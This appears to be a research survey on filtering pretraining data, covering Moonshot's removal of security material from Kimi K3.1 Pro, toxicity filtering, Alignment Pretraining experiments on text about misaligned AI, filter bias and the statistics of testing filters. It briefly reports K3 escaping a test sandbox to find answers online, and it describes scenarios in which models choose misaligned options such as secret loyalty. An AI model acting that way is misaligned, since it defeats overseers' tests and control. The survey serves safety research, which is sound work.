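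The paired comparison is still valuable. Without the unfiltered version's score, an outsider would see only that the new model was much better at exploitation than K3, and couldn't tell whether the filter had any effect.

Moonshot's goal of not advancing the frontier of hacking ability was also modest. Maier reports the company's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, the filter moved the model from just above DeepSeek's open model to just below it. K3.1 Pro also trailed newer closed models on two other tests in ITHome's table. On ExploitBench it scored 74.7, compared with 83.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, 91.0 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitGym it scored 20.7, while those models scored between 30.4 and 42.4. The table has no scores for the unfiltered version on either test, so it doesn't show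 whether the filter caused these gaps.

A goal defined relative to other models allows more dangerous ability each time a competitor releases a stronger model. Moonshot defends this goal by arguing that the ability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, for example by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Governments may set stricter limits. According to The Indian Express, China proposed export controls in October 2026 that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. If published weights counted as exports, such rules would give Chinese developers a legal reason to filter.

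### What Moonshot's comparison leaves out

Moonshot ran the test itself, and nobody outside the company had verified the result when it announced the model. It is also unclear how closely the two versions match. If Moonshot removed security exercises without replacing them, the filtered model had less practice at long programming tasks, which might lower its score for reasons unrelated to hacking knowledge. As Maier points out, the announcement gives no information about the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot removed a few thousand documents or a large part of its programming text.

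The filter's effect on ordinary coding is also unknown. K3.1 Pro codes well by Moonshot's own figures. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. On an internal test of long programming tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. But K3.1 Pro also had much more training than K3, so this improvement doesn't isolate the filter's effect. On Program Bench, K3.1 Pro scored only 31.5, while Opus 5.5 scored 65.0. Only the unfiltered version's coding scores could show whether the filter contributed to that weak result.

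The announcement also did not include a test of whether further training could restore what the filter removed. There may be little to restore, since completely reversing the filter's effect would only raise the model's score from 81.0% to 90.5%.

### How the governments' tests of Kimi K3 compare

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 shortly after its launch in July 2026. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, but K3 never reached the final stage, in which a model runs code of its choosing. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

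In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate how well K3 would do against a well-protected company.

On Moonshot's test, K3 succeeded on a third of the tasks, even though success required the same final stage that it never reached on ExploitBench. Moonshot's tasks must therefore be easier, or its set-up must give the model more help, so K3.1 Pro's 81% success rate there doesn't mean that it could exploit 81% of comparable flaws elsewhere. But K3.1 Pro's ExploitBench score, 74.7 in Moonshot's table, is more than twice what the two institutes measured for K3. The testers may have used different settings, but a gap this large suggests that the model improved a great deal despite the filter.

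The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. If K3.1 Pro behaves similarly, its training data matters more, because refusals would provide little protection.

### Why hacking is a hard subject to filter

To fix a flaw in a program, an engineer has to find it, work out which inputs trigger it and understand what the program does wrong. An attacker has to do the same before turning the flaw into an exploit. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says that the AI abilities that speed up finding and patching flaws can also help someone exploit them. Much of the knowledge involved, such as how programs use memory, is ordinary computer science that a coding model needs.

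Moonshot ran into this overlap when it tested other companies' models. In its notes on the K3 results, it reported that 10% of the tasks in its in-house coding test had triggered the cyber safeguard of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On another coding test, Claude Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of tasks, perhaps for the same reason. Both were tests of general programming. A training filter that flagged the same material as OpenAI's safeguard would remove a tenth of such tasks from the training data.

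A filter also has less effect on a skill than on a set of facts. Moonshot's test supplies the source code and a hint, so it resembles the open-book tests in *Deep Ignorance*, on which filtered models did almost as well as unfiltered ones. A model that reads code well can work out much of what the task requires from that material. A closed-book test of facts about known flaws might show a larger effect from the same filter, but it would be a weaker measure of what an attacker could do with the model.

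Maier concludes that offensive ability emerges from general training data. This is plausible, since the filtered model kept most of its improvement, but there are at least two other explanations. The filter may have missed a lot of security material, or the extra training may have helped the model use knowledge from K3's pretraining better. To distinguish between these explanations, Moonshot would have to filter a model's data from the start of pretraining, which it would be reluctant to do at this scale just for an experiment.

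### Filtering exercises as well as text

The News International reports that Moonshot's reinforcement-learning environments had come to include vulnerability-research tasks. An environment usually consists of software, an instruction and a program that scores the result. It does not need to contain a worked solution, so a model can become good at exploitation without training on any text about it.

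Suppose two exercises use the same program with the same flaw. One rewards the model for repairing the flaw, and the other for using it to take control of the program. The code is identical and the instructions may be similar, so a text classifier could easily give both the same score. To distinguish them, the developer has to check how each exercise is graded. Even then, the developer faces a tradeoff, because the repair exercise teaches the model to find flaws, but removing it would make the model worse at maintaining software.

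Checking the exercises may not be enough either. According to Constantin, K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test's sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, and finding the answers online. If a model did something similar during reinforcement learning and scored well, training would reinforce the behaviour, even if the exercise had nothing to do with security. A developer would therefore need to screen the model's successful attempts as well as the tasks. Moonshot mentions a shared platform for checking the quality of its environments, but does not say whether it used the platform to find security exercises.

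Many exercises are easier to label by source than web pages, because developers write or buy them for a purpose and often know where each one came from.

### The release of the weights

Moonshot had promised the weights by November 4, 2026, but ITHome reported that it published them on November 5. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the same day. Anyone can download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, under the company's own licence.

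The model's size limits who can use the files. ITHome puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit format and 1.4 terabytes compressed to 4 bits, far too large for a single consumer graphics card. Moonshot recommended at least 64 processors for running K3, which has the same number of parameters. This will keep most individuals from running or fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on their own machines, but not a company or government that can rent a cluster. The protection will weaken as hardware improves. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the UK institute's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", even though such models trail closed ones by four to seven months.

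Agent Arena, an outside ranking, was available when the weights came out. It estimates how much better or worse a model is than average, using evidence from real sessions such as whether users confirm that a task is finished, complain or correct the model. It does not test hacking. On more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above average, compared with 0.9% for K3, and ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall. It also rose from 4.5% below average to 7.9% above on the reliability of its computer commands. The filter clearly did not prevent large gains in practical work, but the ranking can't show whether the model would have done better without it.

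### What other developers disclose

Other large developers have published less about the effects of their filters. In its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining text for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused filters for weapons material that it had built for GPT-4o. It did not say how much text it had removed, and it did not compare the result with an unfiltered model. OpenAI also fine-tuned the larger model adversarially in biology and cybersecurity. This helps show how dangerous the released model could become, but not how much difference the filters made.

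Google's model card for Gemma 3 describes filtering to remove child sexual abuse material, certain personal information and other sensitive data. These filters mainly target illegal and private content rather than material that could teach a model dangerous skills. Meta was vaguer about Llama 4, saying only that it combined data filtering with other data mitigations in pretraining.

An outsider can't tell from such statements exactly what the company removed, how it found the material, how much there was or how it judged the result. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot names the subject it filtered and the stages of training involved, and gives a score with and without the filter. It doesn't disclose how it found the material or how much there was, and its only evidence that the filter worked is one internal test. By giving both scores, Moonshot still discloses more than Anthropic did in stating that it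 had deliberately removed some training data.

Developers of biological models have been much more open. The Evo 2 team published its training data, so others could check what the team had left out. A developer of a language model may have good reason to keep its search terms and examples of removed text secret, since they could guide an attacker to the material. That reason hardly applies to the share of text removed or to the model's coding scores with and without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filter removed and still published such figures for biology.

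## Filtering for behaviour in toxic text and text about misaligned AI

Moonshot removed security material to limit what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do. Developers also filter text to change how a model tends to act, for example whether it insults people, helps with harmful requests or deceives its users. A filter can keep a fact out of a model, but it can't make such behaviour impossible. Any model that writes fluent English can write an insult, and whether it does depends on the prompt and post-training as well as the pretraining text.

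O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this difference is why filtering works less well against such tendencies than against precise knowledge. They also think a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. This is a drawback because developers who filter out abuse usually still want their models to recognise it. Filtering also lowered the models' scores on most kinds of question answering.

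Filtering can change behaviour, at least in small models before post-training. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes models trained on a small collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly lowered their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the reduction in bias came from removing toxic content rather than from shrinking the collection.

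### Safety Pretraining and the effect of each step

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined filtering with several ways of adding text. The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on educational web pages, code and mathematics. A language model first rated a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Two classifiers then scored the rest. One was a language model with 7 billion parameters that followed the same rating instructions, and the other was a much smaller model fine-tuned on 10,000 rated examples. The team used the higher of the two scores to miss as little harmful text as possible.

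They then treated the text according to its score:

- **Rewriting.** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote text with scores from 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, adding context and explaining the risks. One page that merely captioned a photograph of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
- **Refusals.** Text with a score of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why.
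- **Moral lessons.** The team turned these dialogues into articles, so that the lesson did not appear only in conversations.
- **Tagging.** The team inserted a marker at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length. When the finished model writes, a program compares several possible continuations and discards the half after which the model is most likely to produce the marker.

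After post-training that included examples of refusing harmful requests, all the models looked about equally safe. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with.

| Training text | Attack success rate | Change from the row above, in points |
|---|---|---|
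| Unfiltered | 38.8% | – |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| With refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| With tagging added | about 8% | about −12 |

Filtering alone therefore made the model slightly less safe. In their published summary, Maini and colleagues describe a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, and all of it came from the steps that added or marked text. They suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. They also write that the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but by their figures rewriting and refusals each lowered the rate more. How much each step lowered the rate also depends on the order in which the team added the steps.

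The comparison tests only a very strict filter, which dropped everything scored 1 or higher, including much of the mildly sensitive text that might teach a model to handle difficult subjects. A filter that dropped only text scored 4 or 5 might have done better. The test also measures whether a model complies, not whether its answer is correct, so it provides no evidence about filters for dangerous knowledge.

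The last row also needs careful reading, because tagging is designed to work with the program that screens continuations, and anyone with the model's weights could switch that program off. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning left the attack success rate at about 30%, so the model has to see it earlier in training.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that filtering may be useful as a first phase of pretraining. They introduced the other safety interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, models trained only on safe text at first were often the most robust, especially after harmless fine-tuning. With generation that screens for safety, introducing every intervention from the start worked better.

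Other evidence on rewriting is mixed. In the BabyLM experiment, rewriting the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the model that rewrote them introduced its own biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that training on rewritten text substantially reduced toxicity but made the writing slightly worse.

### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to suppress

If a model learns to avoid bad behaviour partly by seeing it, adding toxic text to its training data might improve its behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with Olmo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. They mixed C4, which is nearly free of toxic text, with posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as they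 added 4chan text. They trained two models on each mixture.

The proposed mechanism concerns how a model represents concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Li and colleagues measure how much a concept *i* overlaps with others by its entanglement:

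entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1. Two directions at right angles give a value of 0, two at 60° give 0.5, and two at 10° give 0.98. If the direction for toxicity is close to the direction for an unrelated concept, suppressing toxicity also disturbs that concept. In a tiny artificial model, the team found that rare patterns had high entanglement, which fell as the patterns became more common in the training data. They infer that toxicity is similarly entangled in a model trained on little toxic text.

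The evidence from Olmo-1B is consistent with this but indirect. Linear probes recognised toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained without it. The average difference was only about 1 percentage point, but the model trained with 4chan text also had more components in which the probes were especially accurate. This matters because the team's main method, steering, shifts the activity of 30 of those components away from toxicity while the model generates text.

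The next table gives each model's toxicity score, from 0 to 100, on prompts about minority groups and its loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
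| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before steering or fine-tuning, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the other model was with strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the other, so its advantage is that it needs less steering. The benefit also depends on the method used to reduce toxicity. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reduced toxicity to 39.3 in the model trained without 4chan text and 37.6 in the model trained with it, a small difference. Steering worked best with 10% 4chan text and became less effective above that.

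The team also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using prompts that a program had optimised. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the other model. This gap could be due to chance, given only 200 requests.

These results don't justify leaving weapons text in the training data. Li and colleagues tested a style of writing that most adults could produce, and they did not examine whether facts become easier to remove once a model has learned them well. The treatments also suppress toxicity without removing it, so someone with the weights could switch off the steering and have a more toxic model than the filtered one. Filtered models can also learn to refuse, as Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models did with medical questions despite knowing little medicine.

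### Text about misaligned AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Many such systems appear in novels, films and research papers, and a model that learns to act as an AI assistant might pick up from them how an AI is expected to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was a model from *Deep Ignorance*, taken before its mid-training and given a new mid-training stage. The other three differed from it only in the text about AI in their training data.

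For the filtered model, the team removed documents that contained terms such as "large language models" or the name of an AI company, and documents that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "dangerous". This filter caught all 230 examples of harmful AI that the team had used to design it. It also flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents, including a lot of ordinary technical writing, and the team considers it too crude for a real product.

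The team trained the other two models on unfiltered text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations chose a misaligned action, and in the other they considered the misaligned action but chose the aligned one. The team then gave each model scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI that designed it. The documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team kept another 1,503 out of the documents.

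The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column gives results after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Covered scenarios | Held-out scenarios | Covered scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| More misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| More well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

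Filtering helped here, unlike in *Safety Pretraining*, but adding more text about well-behaved AI helped far more, and a larger share of its benefit remained after post-training. The filtered model kept about 42% of its advantage over the unfiltered one, which fell from 13.8 points to 5.8. The remaining advantage ranged from 4 to 10 points, depending on the instruction. The model trained with the added text kept about 68% of its advantage, which fell from 35.5 points to 24.2. Using filtering as well as the added text, rather than the added text alone, lowered the rate from 9% to 4% before post-training, but only from 9% to 7% after it.

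The scores near 50% are hard to interpret because choosing at random also gives 50%. The unfiltered model's score may reflect confusion about the scenarios rather than a tendency towards misalignment, and the order of the options influenced this model the most. Additional models that saw the misaligned documents only late in training provide stronger evidence that such text can do harm. They chose the misaligned option 67% and 74% of the time, and still did so 42% to 43% of the time after post-training.

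When the same kind of documents appeared throughout training, the rate after post-training was 21%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to correct, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. They have not tested this explanation.

Adding the good examples throughout training lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45%. The largest losses were 11 points each, on a set of easy science questions and on PIQA. The filtered model lost only 1 point on average. Adding good examples only at the end of training, in a run of 1 billion tokens, gave almost the same result after post-training and lowered the average score by 2 points. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model without repeating its pretraining, whereas filtering would require repeating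 it.

Models can also score low without either method. With the same instruction, Olmo 2 7B chose the misaligned option 8% of the time and Olmo 3 7B 13% of the time. The comparison is rough because these models are more capable and were trained differently, but it suggests that better post-training might achieve much of the same effect.

The benefits survived further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of harmless material, but not fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which made all four models broadly misaligned. The scenarios also measure which option a small model picks, not what a capable one would do over a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that the study left open whether the effect carries over to frontier models, lasts through their reasoning training and changes how they behave as agents. Geodesic Research, the group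 behind the study, reports that frontier developers now use such techniques, but calls them "not a one-size-fits-all solution".

Tice and colleagues do not expect to recommend filtering out text about AI in general. In the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of them argued that this filtering would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, and so less useful for safety research and advising policymakers. But they see a case for leaving out detailed research on how developers oversee AI systems, because it could help a model work out when someone is watching.

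*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) explores an alternative to deleting such text. The model is trained on documents stating that misaligned behaviour belongs to a special mode, which a marker in the developer's instructions turns on. This is meant to let the model learn from examples of bad behaviour without adopting it outside that mode. As with Token Inoculation, anyone who runs the model on their own machines could supply the marker.

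### Whose text toxicity filters remove

A toxicity filter can also remove harmless text by or about minorities. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two 2021 studies which found that filtering out toxic text also removed text in minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. Another 2021 audit, cited in *Data Caricatures* (2025), found that the word list used for C4 removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American Language. Part of the problem is that a word list ignores context. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that someone may mention a slur in order to discuss it.

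Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same web text. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent developers rarely publish their filters or describe them in detail. They then took five samples of about 103,000 documents from Common Crawl and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people, to count how many mentions of each group a filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in Western countries.

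| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

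The C4 list and the fastText classifier removed mentions of women at about two to three times the rate for men from the same group of countries. The Perspective classifier removed mentions of women and men at almost the same rate, and no classifier removed more than 1% of any group's mentions. Even when the average rate is that low, a small group, such as writers in a particular dialect, can lose a large share of its text.

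Some removals were not mistakes. Among Western women, the occupation that the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, and many developers remove pornography on purpose. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not check which of the removed sentences were harmless. They also counted only people with an entry in the database, so their results provide little evidence about text written by minorities or text about people who are not famous.

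The filters also differed in what they flagged as toxic. Another classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. A developer's choice of filter therefore determines what counts as toxic, and probably also which groups lose the most text.

Quality filters may do more damage than toxicity filters, because they remove far more. The filter based on resemblance to Wikipedia removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. It was also a poor substitute for a toxicity filter, since it kept about 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 85% of all sentences. *SLAyiNG* (2025) examined queer slang in the dataset for an earlier Olmo model. A model trained on that dataset was worse at predicting slang terms that the quality filter had scored low, while toxicity scores made no significant difference.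 This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a developer who checks only the toxicity filter for bias could miss the larger source of loss.

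## How to design a test of a filter

The study of queer slang could report only a correlation, because nobody had trained a matching model without the quality filter. To learn what a filter causes, a developer needs such a pair of models, and a pair the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* costs more than $100,000 at current prices. It therefore makes sense to start with the cheaper checks:

1. Have experts label a sample of the real training text and compare their labels with the classifier's.
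2. Train pairs of models that differ only in the filter.
3. Test both models on the forget domain, on neighbouring subjects and on distant ones.
4. Repeat the tests after giving the models solved examples, further training, documents and tools.

None of the studies described so far did all four in full.

### Checking the classifier on real text

The labelled sample should come from the text that the filter will process, because the Anthropic classifier that did best on artificial documents produced the company's worst filter. Precision is fairly easy to measure this way. In the earlier example of one million documents, the filter removed 950 unwanted documents and 9,990 harmless ones. Experts who read 500 of the removed documents would find about 43 unwanted ones, or 8.6%, which is close to the true precision of 8.7%.

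Recall is much harder to measure, because the 50 documents that the filter missed are among the 989,060 that it kept. Experts who read a random sample of 1,000 kept documents would probably find nothing unwanted. That result would show only that the unwanted share is probably below 3 in 1,000. The filter could still have missed almost 3,000 documents, which would make recall 24% instead of 95%.

The remedy is to sample unevenly. Experts read many documents that scored just below the threshold or contain a suspicious term, and only a few that scored near zero. Each labelled document is then weighted by the number of documents it represents. At least two experts should label the same documents independently, because their disagreements limit how precisely anyone can measure the classifier's errors.

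This check can identify a poor classifier, but it isn't enough to choose a threshold. In *DETER*, the threshold with the highest F1 score would have left 15% of medical documents in the training text. The developer should therefore test several thresholds in the next stage.

### Controls for paired runs

Two models can differ for reasons unrelated to the subject a filter removed. Each control in the table rules out one of these reasons. A random seed is the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training text.

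| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of training tokens | Blaming the missing subject for a loss that comes from shorter training |
| A run with the same amount of text removed at random | Blaming the missing subject for a loss that removing any text would cause |
| A stated choice of replacement data | Treating the effect of the added text as an effect of the removal |
| Several thresholds | Judging a method by one setting, or mistaking a stricter filter for a more precise one |
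| Several runs with different random seeds | Taking a lucky or unlucky run for an effect of the filter |

The run with random removal has to follow the same procedure as the filtered run, including how the developer makes up for the removed tokens. *Bergson* used this control to compare influential tokens with random ones, though only in fine-tuning. One random selection may not be enough. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes models with 3.33 billion parameters trained on random selections from FineWeb-Edu. Their average scores had a standard deviation of 0.45 points between selections, but only 0.09 points between training seeds with the selection fixed. At 1.34 billion parameters, scores varied more between seeds (0.41 points) than between selections (0.26 points). These estimates are rough because each comes from three runs.

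Random removal also leaves the mix of genres about the same, but a filter may change it. In the published examples from O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter, most of the mid-training documents were academic papers. A further run that removed the same number of harmless papers would show whether a drop in biology performance came from losing that subject matter or from having fewer papers.

The choice of replacement data can change the result in either direction. General web text can exaggerate the filter's damage to the model's knowledge of biology, while harmless biology papers may contain unwanted passages that the classifier missed. Either choice can be sensible if the developer reports it.

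Researchers comparing two filters need to test each at several thresholds, so that they can compare the damage to useful subjects at the same reduction in the forget domain. The developer should then train a new pair of models at the chosen threshold to confirm the result.

A test also needs to control for overlap between its material and the training data. Maiwald and colleagues dropped any test protein that was nearly identical to one in a model's training data. Without a similar check in a text experiment, an unfiltered model might answer a question because it has memorized the exact passage the question was based on, which would make the filter appear to have removed more understanding than it did.

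### Forget, neighbouring and distant subjects

A test can detect a filter's effect only if the unfiltered model knows the subject. Rathi and Radford found that their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for multiple-choice tests to give any signal, so they measured how well those models predicted text. Even their largest models did poorly when trained on ordinary FineWeb instead of FineWeb-Edu. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, then used their remaining compute for the filtered models.

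Filtering is likely to do most of its damage to neighbouring subjects. A developer filtering text on biological weapons might use general microbiology as a neighbouring subject and law as a distant one. The test texts for different subjects often overlap. For example, a biology paper may contain several paragraphs of medicine, and a model without medical knowledge will predict the paper badly even if its knowledge of biology is intact. Rathi and Radford therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 remove medical documents from their non-medical test sets and non-medical documents from their medical ones, then removed stray tokens from the documents that remained.

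A developer should decide in advance how large a drop in performance it would accept on the subjects it wants to keep, then test whether the data rule out a larger one. Reporting "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss real damage. Maiwald and colleagues set a limit in advance for non-viral proteins and showed that filtering changed the model's loss by less than 0.02 in either direction.

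Ruling out a small loss of knowledge with multiple-choice questions takes a large test. Two models that score the same on 400 biology questions may still differ by almost 5 points in actual knowledge. To rule out a loss of more than 2 points, a developer would need about 1,700 questions, even if the two models scored the same.

### Testing again with more help

A model may fail a question asked without examples because the format is unfamiliar, even if it has the relevant knowledge. Adding solved examples to the prompt takes almost no effort and helps to distinguish this problem from missing knowledge.

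Testing a filter against further training takes more care, because a badly chosen learning rate can make the filter look more durable than it is. The learning rate sets how much each step changes the model, and a rate that suits one model may not suit another. Rathi and Radford avoided this problem by choosing, for each model, the rate at which it caught up with the unfiltered model in the fewest steps. O'Brien and colleagues ran two attacks that trained all parameters and two that trained a small set of added parameters, then plotted the average of the four. An attacker would keep the best result, so a developer should report the strongest attack as well as the average.

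The unfiltered model should get the same further training as the filtered model, because it may improve too. Maiwald and colleagues define recovery as reaching the unfiltered model's original score. A filtered model can do that and still score below an unfiltered model that an attacker has given the same amount of training.

Next, the developer gives the model documents. Supplying a passage that contains the answer tests whether the model can understand what it reads. A search tool that returns many irrelevant pages also tests whether the model can recognise what it needs, which may be harder for a model that hasn't learned the subject. The final test should combine further training with documents, since that combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

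### How large does a drop have to be?

Suppose a model gets about half of 868 questions right, the number in the robust version of WMDP-Bio. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such questions as a random sample of all the questions that the writers could have asked. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

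√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 868) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points

If a filtered model has about the same error and the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of:

√(1.7² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.4 points

Researchers usually call a difference clear if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 4.7 points. A drop of less than about 5 points could therefore be chance. The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the score on these questions by 9.3 points, from 43.2% to 33.9%, which is well over that threshold. The 0.8-point difference between the weak and strong filters is much too small to rank them.

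A developer can do better by comparing the two models question by question. Both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Suppose only the unfiltered model is right on 104 questions and only the filtered model is right on 69. They agree on the rest. The drop is 35 ÷ 868, or 4.0 points, and the models disagree on 173 ÷ 868, or 19.9%, of the questions. The standard error is then:

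√((0.199 − 0.040²) ÷ 868) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points

The same 4-point drop is now 2.7 standard errors from zero, so it is clear. For this calculation, the developer must save each model's answer to every question, not just the totals.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. It found that on many tests, when two models are compared question by question, the error of the difference is about as large as the error of one model's score. For 868 questions that error is 1.7 points, and the smallest clear drop falls from 4.7 to 3.3 points. But the test would detect a true effect of 3.3 points only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect would have to be about 4.8 points. A developer can calculate this before paying for any training and write more questions if necessary.

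Related questions make the error larger. If a writer draws five questions from one paper, a model that has learned the paper may get all five right, so they provide less information than five independent questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the estimated error.

### Variation between training runs

These calculations treat the two models as given. If the developer trained the unfiltered model again with another seed, the new model would score somewhat differently, and the developer can't estimate by how much from the questions alone. The seed affects both the starting parameters and the order of the text, and holding only one of them fixed reduces the variation only a little. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when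 both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters did and 0.0072 when only the order did.

Estimates of how much test scores vary between training runs differ a lot. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports five pretraining runs on randomly chosen data, in which the standard deviation of scores was between 0.18 and 0.55 points on six tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found much more variation in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

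The next table assumes a standard deviation of 1 point between runs and adds it to the error from the 868 questions. The last two rows slightly overstate the total error because the two kinds of error partly overlap.

| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest clear drop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Question by question | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Question by question, with one run of each model | 2.2 | 4.3 |
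| Question by question, with three runs of each model | 1.9 | 3.7 |

Variation between runs could be much larger than this. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between runs was about twice the sampling error. If the same were true here, even a 9-point drop between single runs would not be clear evidence of an effect. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may well be less stable than pretraining, so the variation between pretraining runs would need to be measured rather than estimated from this result.

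*Deep Ignorance* is partly protected against this problem. Its four filtered models all scored at least 5 points below the unfiltered one on the robust questions, and chance is unlikely to have lowered all four scores. But all four comparisons use the same unfiltered model. If that model scored high by chance, every filter would look more effective than it was.

A developer who can do only one extra training run should usually train a second unfiltered model. The difference between the two unfiltered models shows how large a gap can appear without a filter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea, called a null test, to two samples from one model.

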